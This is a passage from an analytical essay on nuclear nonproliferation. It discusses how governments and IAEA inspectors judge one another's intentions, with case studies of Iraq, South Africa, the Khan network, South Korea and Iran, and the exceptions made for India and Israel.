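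Democracies have also frightened their neighbours. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility, at Dimona, during the crisis of 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War of 1991 and missed. (Israel had nuclear weapons by then, so the attack does not contradict Fuhrmann's claim.) Having an elected government evidently did little to reassure rivals that had already fought Israel or India.

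The record of strikes is also a poor measure of distrust, because a frightened government may be too weak to attack. Fuhrmann's example is Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed South Africa's nuclear plants on its own. Stronger governments can be held back by fear of the consequences. India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials expected international condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down Israel's request that the United States bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected a severe backlash, and Israel then bombed it alone.

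These accounts are hard to reconcile with the statistics, because Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of condemnation or retaliation deters states. One possible reason is that they studied serious plans as well as actual attacks, so a government that planned a raid and then backed out still counts as having considered one. Another is that leaders prefer to cite prudence when they explain their decisions afterwards. Such attacks seem to be getting more common. Horschig, in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, found an upward trend in preventive strikes between 1942 and 2023, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, as the Israeli BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) recounts.

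Critics see the same pattern in milder responses to distrust, such as sanctions. Shymanska (2018), in *Regime type and US response to nuclear weapons programs*, contrasts Iran, Iraq and Libya, which the United States punished with sanctions, with India, Israel and Pakistan, which she describes as democratic allies exempt from pressure. This overstates the contrast, since the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both tested bombs in 1998, and generals have ruled Pakistan for much of its history. But the United States lifted most of those sanctions within a few years, once it wanted both countries' help after the attacks of September 2001. It did so more because its interests had changed than because it had learned anything about whether the two governments could be trusted.

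### Dictators, democracies and the bomb

For years most scholars thought regime type barely helped predict which states would seek nuclear weapons, because several statistical studies had found little or no difference between democracies and non-democracies. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that this comparison lumped together very different kinds of dictatorship. In a personalist dictatorship, one person dominates the army, the ruling party and the security services, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. In other dictatorships, a party or a group of generals can restrain the leader or remove him, as the Soviet party removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

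A personalist ruler has an unusual reason to want nuclear weapons. He needs protection from foreign enemies, but a strong army might overthrow him, and scientists can build a deterrent without giving his generals more power. He also has few colleagues who can object to the cost or to the sanctions that may follow.

In a draft of the paper covering 1946 to 2009, Way and Weeks (2012) rated rulers on eight questions, including whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. Personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4 per cent of their years in power according to one list of nuclear programmes, and 7 per cent according to another. For all other regimes, the figures were 2.7 and 2.1 per cent respectively.

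Counting years gives extra weight to regimes that try for a long time and fail, as Libya did from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore also looked at how likely each kind of regime was to start a programme. In one version of the model, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start one in any year. This result is less certain because there were only 15 or 17 starts, and in some versions of the model it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

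The comparison cannot prove that personal rule causes nuclear ambition, because something else, such as a dangerous neighbourhood, might produce both. Way and Weeks tried to allow for this by adjusting for how many countries each state bordered. They left out of their main models anything that a personalist ruler might bring about himself, such as frequent military disputes, since adjusting for these could hide part of his effect. The result held when they added these factors, and when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. This is good evidence for a real association, and it supports premise 3, that governments differ in how likely they are to cause harm.

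It helps much less with premise 4, that outsiders can tell which governments are the more likely ones. Suppose a minister knows only that a country is a personalist dictatorship. Even on the higher figure, the chance that it is pursuing a bomb in a given year is about 7 per cent, so the minister should be about 93 per cent confident that it is not. That is well above the 67 per cent threshold for restraint in the earlier illustration of Kydd's model. The risk would be higher over twenty years, but a rule that treated every such dictator as a nuclear threat would usually be wrong.

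The same rule would have missed most of the states that now have the bomb. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel were all democracies when they built theirs, and the United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. It does not appear in Way and Weeks's main models because their data begin in 1946 and they dropped countries once they had the bomb. Matthew Kroenig, whom they cite, found that democracies were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, perhaps because the weapons are often popular with voters.

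Democratic institutions did little to slow some of these programmes. In 1947, a small committee of ministers in Clement Attlee's government decided to build a British bomb, without telling Parliament. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. A legislature can restrain a leader only if its members know what the leader is doing, and nuclear work is among the most secret things a government does.

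An overseer might reply that who would misuse a bomb matters more than who builds it. On this view, a British bomb is less alarming than an Iraqi one would have been, even though only Britain succeeded in building one. Way and Weeks did not study misuse, and nobody could study it statistically, because only one country has used the bomb in war. The belief that democracies are safer owners therefore depends on arguments about how they behave in general. It may be right, but the history of nuclear weapons offers very little evidence to test it.

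### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel where it should be. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. They did some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit, and built a much larger plant elsewhere.

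The inspectors' conclusion about the declared fuel was correct, but it was easy to mistake for a judgement of Iraq's nuclear activities as a whole. Foreign governments were freer to suspect Iraq, but several had reasons not to. The United States and France, among others, supported Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Western firms sold it equipment that its weapons scientists could use. Fuhrmann recounts that some of Iraq's nuclear sites escaped American bombing in 1991 partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

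Iraq also came close to using the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel and make a single bomb before the inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. A government can keep its commitments for years and then break them when its circumstances change, so a clean record is only modest evidence of how it will behave in a crisis.

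Israel had judged Iraq more harshly. In June 1981 its air force destroyed Osirak, a reactor under IAEA safeguards that France had supplied for peaceful use. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the strike, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. The discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme seemed to prove him right about Saddam's ambitions.

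But the raid may have helped create the programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that it triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, although it forced the Iraqis onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She found that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), said the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

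The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, also warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and leave outsiders falsely reassured. Defenders of the raid answer that the slower route gained valuable time, and that with a working reactor Saddam might have had a bomb before he invaded Kuwait. Nobody can test that claim. It is also impossible to say clearly whether Israel's judgement in 1981 was accurate, because the raid changed the government Israel was judging.

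### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After the Gulf War, inspectors with exceptional powers dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and for almost four years outsiders had little direct evidence of what Iraq was doing. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied heavily on its attempts to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

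Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He said that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges and that documents purporting to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led a separate team looking for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, was more cautious. His inspectors had found no stockpiles, but Iraq had not accounted for all the weapons it once had. He asked for months more. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

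The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that Saddam had hoped to restore some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, and that he had not wanted to look defenceless to Iran. The invading governments may therefore have been right to distrust his intentions, but they were wrong to treat those intentions as evidence that he was already acting on them.

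Past deception made that mistake easier. Iraq had hidden its enrichment work before 1991 and lied to inspectors for years afterwards. American analysts knew that their predecessors had underestimated it. An official American commission found in 2005 that analysts had come to assume Iraq had the weapons and to require proof that it did not. When inspectors found nothing, people who started from that assumption could take it as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, and inspections could not then correct their belief.

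The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqis. In Iraq, trusting a government too little was just as irreversible as trusting one too much, which is the mistake people usually have in mind when they worry about a grave and irreversible wrong guess (premise 2).

Saddam was a personalist dictator with a record of aggression in both 1989 and 2002. Anyone who judged Iraq by its regime type or its wars would have concluded in both years that it had a bomb programme, which was true in 1989 and false in 2002. Inspectors missed the programme when they mostly visited declared sites, but were right later, when they could go almost anywhere and knew in detail how Iraq had cheated before.

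### South Africa's bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and had started on a seventh. Its government at the time ruled in the interests of a white minority, but it had a parliament, contested elections for white voters and regular changes of leader, so it was not a personalist dictatorship. The country had not joined the NPT, so the IAEA did not inspect its enrichment plant.

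Other governments suspected South Africa early on. In 1977 the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert and alerted the United States. Pressure from both superpowers and other governments helped to stop the test. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union also asked the United States to help it attack South Africa's enrichment plant, known as the Y Plant, but the Americans did not take up the idea. South Africa went on to build its bombs. The other governments' suspicions were correct, but they could not confirm how far the programme had gone.

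President F. W. de Klerk took office in 1989 and ordered South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled. The country joined the NPT in July 1991, and in March 1993, after the weapons were gone, de Klerk told parliament about them. He attributed the decision to the end of the Cold War and a safer southern Africa, where Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Others suspect that the government also wanted to keep the bombs from the Black majority government that was likely to follow. Both explanations could be true, but if the second is, the decision had less to do with rejecting nuclear weapons than with who would inherit them.

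Because South Africa had dismantled its six bombs in secret, the IAEA had to rely mainly on the country's own records to judge whether it was hiding another. South Africa offered inspectors access to any site, including former weapons facilities. The inspectors interviewed staff and used years of operating records to estimate how much uranium the Y Plant could have enriched, then compared this with the material they could measure. They found no sign that any was missing.

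Giving up finished weapons and opening its records is a large sacrifice for a government, and Kydd's argument suggests that outsiders should find it convincing for that reason. De Klerk changed South Africa's nuclear policy before the country's political system changed, as the first election open to all adults was in 1994. A judgement based on that system in 1988 would have been out of date within two years. Premise 3 is true of governments at a given moment, but overseers who use it to rank countries permanently will miss such changes.

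### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan began his career in the Netherlands, one of the countries that other governments worried about least. In the early 1970s he worked there for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers, and used them to build up the country's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They also gave Libya drawings for a nuclear weapon.

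The network's suppliers and middlemen were spread across places such as Switzerland, Germany, Turkey, South Africa, Malaysia and Dubai, and many looked like ordinary engineering firms. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the BBC China, carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and its disclosures exposed much of the rest of the network.

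Khan's televised confession followed in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for years and never let the IAEA or American investigators question him directly. In 2008 Khan partly withdrew his confession, saying that the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. The government denied this. Both Khan and the government had an interest in their own accounts being believed, and outsiders could not check either account against the army's records.

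Regime type was of little help here, because the network's sales continued under both elected and military governments in Pakistan. Judging Pakistan's leaders well would not have been enough either, since an overseer would also have had to worry about a Dutch company's security and a factory in Malaysia, in countries whose governments did not want to help Libya get a bomb. Some of the people who spread centrifuge technology did not work for any government, whereas premise 3 treats governments as the source of the harm.

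### How often outsiders are right

These cases are famous because somebody got them wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often governments misjudge one another. Many judgements have been sound. Inspectors were right in 1992 that North Korea's declaration was inaccurate, and Israeli intelligence was right about the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. An error rate would also have to include mistakes that nobody has discovered. Others learn that their trust was misplaced only if they discover a hidden programme, and they may never learn that their suspicion was misplaced, because few governments open themselves to inspection as fully as South Africa did.

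Even good judgement produces many false alarms when the activity in question is rare. Suppose that 5 of 155 countries are secretly working on a bomb, and that an intelligence service identifies 80 per cent of those that are and clears 90 per cent of those that are not. These figures are invented, and probably generous. The service will suspect 4 of the 5 guilty countries and 15 of the 150 innocent ones. Only 4 of its 19 suspects, or about one in five, will be guilty.

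Whether that is good enough depends on what the service's government does next. Sending extra inspectors to all 19 countries would cost some money and cause some offence, but it would probably clear most of the 15. Bombing all 19 would be monstrous. Premise 4 therefore has no single standard of accuracy to meet, because a suspicion strong enough to justify another inspection can be far too weak to justify a war.

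## Equal rules and unequal suspicion in nuclear inspections

The IAEA has promised its members that it will not discriminate between them. In the first two decades of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it kept this promise by inspecting plants and paying little attention to the countries they were in. By the late 1980s its staff had a checklist for each type of plant, the safeguards criteria, which set how often inspectors should come and what they should measure. Two reactors of the same type got much the same inspections whoever owned them. The criteria were based on the assumption that any state might already have everything else it needed for a bomb, so inspectors did not have to assess individual governments.

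The rule was even-handed, but under it inspectors went wherever the declared material was. Canada, Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and took up much of the agency's time, while Iraq, which had declared very little, took up hardly any. After Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, the inspectors also had to look for things a state had not declared. They could not work out where to look from a checklist for declared plants, so they had to learn more about each country.

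### From the plant to the whole state

In the early 1990s the IAEA's Board asked the agency to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, and in 2001 the agency began using inspection plans for individual states. In 2004 it named this practice the state-level concept. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* reports that by the end of 2019 the agency had plans for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

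The IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, explained the method to the Board in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Analysts first work out every technically plausible path by which a state could get material for a bomb. If a state's only nuclear plant is a reactor, one path would be to extract plutonium from the spent fuel in a secret reprocessing plant. The analysts then consider how inspectors might notice this, for instance by taking dust samples at research institutes or following what the country's scientists publish. Finally, they rank the paths and plan the year's inspections around the most important.

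In *IAEA Safeguards System*, Bytchkov and Cooley, a Russian and an American expert, write that a path counts as plausible if the state could use it to obtain a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. The Secretariat says the analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of them.

To adapt the plan to the country, the Secretariat uses six "state-specific factors":

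1. the type of safeguards agreement the state has, and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it;
2. its nuclear plants and related technical capabilities;
3. the technical capabilities of its own (or its region's) system for accounting for nuclear material;
4. whether the IAEA can use certain methods there, such as remote cameras or unannounced inspections;
5. how well the state and the IAEA cooperate over safeguards;
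6. the IAEA's experience of inspecting there.

The Secretariat called this list exhaustive a year later, in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), and gave examples. Cooperation includes sending complete reports on time, letting inspectors in, answering their questions and issuing their visas. Experience includes unresolved discrepancies, but also power cuts and murky water in spent fuel ponds.

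None of the six factors is about whether a government wants a bomb. The third concerns distrust of a government's competence, and the fifth comes closest to distrust of its intentions, since a government with something to hide has a reason to delay visas. But a government may also be slow because its nuclear regulator has only a few employees. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, say that poor cooperation should not change which paths inspectors worry about, though covering those paths may take more inspections.

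### The broader conclusion

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state it inspects. For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, it can conclude only that the *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol in force, and the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA reports that it did so in 2024 for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements, including Morocco for the first time.

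The broader conclusion earns a state lighter inspection. Inspectors may choose some of the plausible paths to a bomb each year and leave others for later, whereas the yearly plan for a state without the conclusion has to cover them all. Cooley and Moran give the example of spent fuel at a power station, where the agency might accept a lower chance of detecting a theft, or a longer delay before noticing it. The operator loses less working time to inspections, and the IAEA can send its inspectors elsewhere.

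This resembles the strategy in the game theory study described earlier, in which players stop checking a partner who has cooperated often enough. It carries the same risk, because a government that stops complying after earning the conclusion is less likely to be caught at once. The IAEA limits the risk by reviewing the conclusion every year and continuing to inspect the most sensitive material.

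A state can also lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. Libya had it, but civil war kept inspectors away from some sites, and Mayhew reports that in 2019 the agency could no longer draw that conclusion. The agency had not accused Libya of cheating, but it no longer had the evidence it needed.

States with little or no nuclear material can get very light inspection by signing a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual duties. Under the original version, a state does not have to send an initial report on its material, and the IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to reach a sound conclusion. Saudi Arabia had such a protocol until the end of 2024, although its crown prince had said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. If inspectors had gone by governments' stated intentions, they would have watched Saudi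 Arabia much more closely.

### The quarrel over foreign intelligence

The IAEA has no spies, so if a government hides a plant well, another country's intelligence service will often be the first outsider to learn of it. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency's head, Hans Blix, proposed that two specialists in his office should receive such information and advise him on whether to use it. Western governments supported him, but many developing countries feared that the IAEA would become another Interpol, acting on whatever national intelligence services chose to pass on, according to a personal article by two Russian diplomats (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020, *IAEA Verification Activities*). The Board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could obtain additional information, but it did not settle how the agency should handle tips from governments.

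The argument resumed in 2012, when the Secretariat described its state-level plans in more detail. The Russian delegation accused it of taking decisions "behind closed doors". Mayhew thinks the Secretariat had explained itself badly, partly by using the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which some governments took to mean inspections driven by intelligence. Those governments also had in mind the Board's 2011 finding that Syria was in non-compliance, which was based largely on American intelligence.

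Maslov and Ustinov claim that almost every finding of non-compliance by the IAEA Board has been based on information from third parties. They also describe the archive that Israel said its agents had stolen from Tehran in 2018 and passed to the agency. The IAEA later asked Iran about undeclared sites, without referring directly to the archive, and Iran replied that it had no duty to answer questions based on fabricated papers. In June 2020 the Board voted to demand access, the first time in almost ten years that it had needed a vote on a safeguards resolution.

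The Secretariat says that such information is a very small part of what it uses. It receives about 700,000 entries in accounting reports a year, and it checks every tip against other evidence before acting. In most cases it settles the matter with the state concerned. This is reassuring about routine work but does not answer the objection, because one tip about a hidden building can matter more than all the accounting entries. A better defence is the agency's record, which includes exposing the false Niger documents before the Iraq war.

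Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, described a more basic difficulty to Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*. He said that governments that supply intelligence often forbid the agency to show it to the accused state, which then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence. He thinks the agency can ask questions based on such intelligence but needs its own evidence before going further.

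Russia has proposed that the Secretariat use third-party information in its conclusions only if it is ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. This would protect an innocent government from forged evidence, but it would also reveal to a guilty one which of its buildings had been photographed or which of its officials had talked, and intelligence services would probably share less. Western governments have dismissed the idea as micromanagement. Rauf's distinction is more workable because it lets inspectors follow up a secret tip but doesn't let anyone use the tip as evidence that a state broke the rules.

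Russia does not always object to suspicion. TASS's *West's real threat to nuclear non-proliferation* reported that in March 2026 its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, asked the IAEA to pay more attention to inspections in Western countries whose leaders were publicly discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons, although political speeches are not among the six factors. Mehr News Agency's *Western pressure on Iran undermines IAEA impartiality* reported that by November he was again accusing Western governments of using safeguards as a political tool against countries they opposed. Each side tends to describe its own requests as technical. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement*, for example, called a 2025 Board resolution about Iran "technical, apolitical".

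### Are the factors objective?

The Secretariat replies to its critics that the six factors rest on facts, leave out politics and are "not used to rate or grade States". The list supports this, since it omits a country's alliances, religion and form of government, all of which affected the voters and governments described earlier. Simple favouritism also explains the results poorly. Cuba has received the broader conclusion despite decades of American sanctions, while Argentina and Brazil, usually on far better terms with the United States, went without it for many years because they had no Additional Protocol.

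The type of agreement, the nuclear plants and the methods the IAEA can use have caused little controversy. The other three factors have caused more. Some developing countries feared that judging a state's accounting system would count against poorer governments. Mayhew replies that a good system reduces inspections, that a weak one usually brings offers of training, and that no factor sets a minimum standard for the broader conclusion. He also thinks cooperation can be measured, because anyone can check whether a report arrived on time or an inspector got a visa.

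But measuring a delay does not show how much it matters. Cooley and Moran considered quantifying the factors and concluded that the general characteristics "cannot be meaningfully quantified", although some of their elements could be. Combining the elements into one score would require weights, and they expected culture and politics to influence those weights. They favour safeguards and wrote from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, so they had no obvious reason to help the Russian case.

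The IAEA in effect grades states, though it publishes no ranking. It sorts them into those that have the broader conclusion and those that do not, and this affects how much inspection they get. Cooley and Moran say that some states with an Additional Protocol lack the conclusion because the agency judged their cooperation deficient in important areas. A government in that position could reasonably feel that it had received a failing grade.

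The reply is weakest on whether anyone else can check the judgements. The Secretariat's plan for each state is an internal document, and Bytchkov and Cooley point out that even that state cannot read it. The number of paths the analysts find depends partly on how long they estimate the country would need to develop a missing technology. When Bytchkov and Cooley wrote, no outsider had independently assessed the plans. They recommended that the Secretariat compare its plans for consistency and report more to member states.

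Some of this secrecy is justified, because a government that knew which paths inspectors would neglect next year could use them. Independent auditors bound to confidentiality could still compare how the IAEA treated similar states. Without such a check, governments have to trust the Secretariat's impartiality, and some doubt it because the United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

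### South Korea and Iran

Politics is most visible when the Secretariat passes a case to the Board. In November 2004 the Board considered two countries that had hidden nuclear work from inspectors, and it eventually treated them very differently.

| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | About 0.2 g of uranium enriched with lasers in 2000, to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most; about 0.7 g of plutonium separated in the early 1980s; about 150 kg of uranium metal | Centrifuge development over some 18 years, including tests with uranium; laser enrichment; small amounts of plutonium; 1.8 tonnes of imported uranium |
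| Disclosure | The government declared the enrichment in August 2004, under its new Additional Protocol, and admitted the plutonium work soon afterwards | An exile group publicised two secret sites in 2002, and Iran admitted further work in stages as inspectors questioned it |
| The Board's response | "Serious concern" in November 2004, with no finding of non-compliance | A finding of non-compliance in September 2005 and a report to the Security Council in February 2006 |

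South Korea's plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. Its government said a few scientists had done the laser work out of curiosity and without its knowledge. Iran had been preparing to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and its highest officials knew. On quantity alone, other governments had much more reason to worry about Iran.

But South Korea's disclosure was less spontaneous than it looked. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium in samples they took in 1997, and the government had refused requests to visit its laser laboratories before the protocol came into force. The enriched uranium, though only a tiny amount, had also reached 77 per cent, far above the level a power reactor needs. In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee had started a nuclear weapons programme and dropped it under American pressure, so South Korea's past gave some grounds for suspicion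 too.

Legally, the Board could be lenient because the IAEA's founding statute does not define non-compliance and leaves the finding to the Board's judgement. In South Korea's case, the Board noted that the quantities were not significant, that the experiments did not seem to have continued and that the government was cooperating. Supporters of the decision argue that reporting every breach, however small, would discourage other governments from confessing.

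The case of Romania makes this explanation less convincing. In 1992 its new government revealed that the communist regime had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. The quantity was smaller than South Korea's and the government had volunteered the information, yet the Board reported Romania to the Security Council. It did so for information only, and Romania suffered no penalty. The Board could have done the same with South Korea. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department in 2004, later argued that it should have, and that it should also have made a finding against Egypt, which had failed to declare some of its nuclear experiments.

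The political explanation is that South Korea was an American ally. Washington was also trying to persuade North Korea to disarm, and a formal case against South Korea would have given the North an easy reason to refuse. But diplomacy also helped Iran for a while. The IAEA reported Iran's failures in 2003, and the Board put off a finding for more than two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran.

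Iran's larger programme and longer concealment justify much of the difference in treatment, but they do not explain why the Board found no breach in South Korea. South Korea later answered the inspectors' questions, and in 2008 the IAEA announced the broader conclusion for it. The leniency therefore did little visible damage there, but it gave Iran and its supporters an example to cite whenever the Board claimed to be applying the law.

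### Nuclear apartheid and nuclear orientalism

Critics of the NPT have a larger complaint than the Board's treatment of particular members. They object that five countries may keep nuclear weapons while others are punished for seeking them, partly on the basis of inspectors' reports. The best-known version of this complaint came from India, which had stayed out of the treaty and tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests that autumn in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*.

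Singh argued that the nuclear powers could not consistently claim that the bomb kept them safe but would endanger everyone else. If deterrence worked in Europe, he saw no reason why it should fail in Asia, where India lay between nuclear-armed China and Pakistan, which China had helped. He also objected to the 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely, which he thought had made the five powers' privilege permanent. Singh was defending his own government's bomb, and by his reasoning any country with dangerous neighbours would be entitled to build one.

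The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had studied scientists at an American weapons laboratory, discussed the same inconsistency in a 1999 essay, "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination". He drew on the literary scholar Edward Said, who used "orientalism" to mean the Western habit of picturing Eastern peoples as childish and irrational. Gusterson thought Western experts did this when they explained why poorer countries should not have the bomb, and he criticised four of their arguments.

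The experts said that poor countries could not afford nuclear weapons, and Gusterson replied that the United States also bought them while many of its own people were in need. The experts also said that deterrence would be unstable between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles could arrive within minutes. He answered that the superpowers had faced similar dangers, since submarines and missiles in Europe had cut their warning times too.

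The experts also doubted that poorer countries had the technical skill to keep nuclear weapons safe. The American record is a fair counterargument. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and in 1979 a training program loaded by mistake made American warning computers show a Soviet attack. Finally, the experts argued that leaders elsewhere were too unstable or fanatical to be trusted, but Gusterson pointed to reckless behaviour by Western leaders and generals.

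Gusterson shows that Western experts often held other countries to standards their own had not met. This undermines any claim that the West deserves its weapons because it is wiser, but it is a weaker objection to closer inspection of some countries. An accident in North Carolina does not make an accident in Pakistan less likely, and experts who apply a double standard may still be right to suspect another country. "The Third World" is also a far cruder category than those used in the better studies of proliferation. Way and Weeks found that dictators who rule alone seek the bomb more often than other rulers, and an overseer can use that finding without assuming anything about Asians or Africans as a group.

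The complaint about disarmament is harder to answer. The five powers promised in Article VI to negotiate towards it, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice said unanimously that this obliged them to conclude negotiations as well as start them. The world's arsenals have shrunk from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of that fall came from cuts by the United States and Russia around the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal is growing.

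### The exceptions for India and Israel

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules for selling nuclear goods. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that did not open all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. This shut out India, Pakistan and Israel.

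In 2005 the United States decided to seek an exemption for India. India offered to separate its civil plants from its military ones and to allow inspections of 14 of the 22 reactors it had built or was building. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol and to continue its pause in nuclear testing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, granted the exemption in September 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way, after heavy American pressure.

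Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal said it brought more of India's reactors under inspection and rewarded a government that had not spread its technology as Pakistan's Khan network had. Critics said India could now run its civil reactors on imported uranium and save its own for bombs. The deal also gave India much of what the NPT promises to countries that give up nuclear weapons, while letting it keep its own. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. Its export record was a good reason to refuse, but the United States also wanted India as a partner against China and a customer for its industry, so it is hard to say how much the decision depended on trust.

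Israel has had a different kind of exception. It built its reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s and 1960s. American experts visited regularly until 1969 but never found the underground plant for separating plutonium. According to historians who have studied declassified papers, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir then reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a bomb, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. Outside analysts estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads. The IAEA inspects a small research reactor at Soreq, but not Dimona.

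Israel's defenders point out that it never joined the treaty and so has not broken it, whereas Iran accepted inspections and then hid work from the inspectors. As law this is sound, and the IAEA has no right to enter a plant that no agreement covers. But it produces an odd incentive, because a government that signs and cheats a little may face sanctions, while one that stays out and builds an arsenal may face none. (North Korea and, for a few years, India and Pakistan did face them.)

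Arab governments have argued for decades that Israel should join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1995 they accepted the treaty's indefinite extension alongside a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. No such zone exists. In 2009 they narrowly won a vote in the IAEA's General Conference calling on Israel to join the treaty, but Israel did not join, and they lost several later votes on the issue.

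### Fewer bombs, and a treaty states chose

Supporters of the NPT can accept much of this and still defend its unequal rules. They argue that every additional nuclear state increases the danger for everyone, including states without the bomb. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs in which a war could turn nuclear, and 20 would make 190. Most pairs would never come close to fighting, but weapons in any new arsenal could also be involved in an accident, stolen or seized in a coup. On this view, the treaty recognises five nuclear states because they had already tested weapons before its 1967 cutoff, whether or not they deserved to have them.

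A few scholars reject the premise that fewer nuclear arsenals are safer. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, so their slow spread might make wars rarer. Few governments have been willing to let their neighbours acquire nuclear weapons on that theory. But if fewer arsenals are safer, the five powers should give up theirs too, and the safety argument can justify exempting India or ignoring Israel only as a concession to states that nobody could persuade to disarm.

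The other reply is that the great powers did not simply impose the treaty. Ireland, which had no bomb and no nuclear-armed ally, campaigned for such an agreement at the United Nations from 1958. Sweden and Switzerland had looked into building bombs before they decided to join. States without the bomb gain from the treaty even if the five keep theirs, because it gives each of them some assurance that its neighbours are not building one. That may explain why few governments leave the treaty, although many complain about Article VI.

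This consent had limits. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under pressure from the United States and Canada, and a government that depends on another country for its defence is not entirely free to refuse. States also agreed to a bargain that included disarmament, so the five powers weaken their case when they rely on others' signatures but neglect the promise they made in return. Iran's present rulers inherited the treaty from the Shah's government, which signed it in 1968, and they kept the commitment after the 1979 revolution, along with the duty to admit inspectors.

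## Iran's nuclear programme under suspicion

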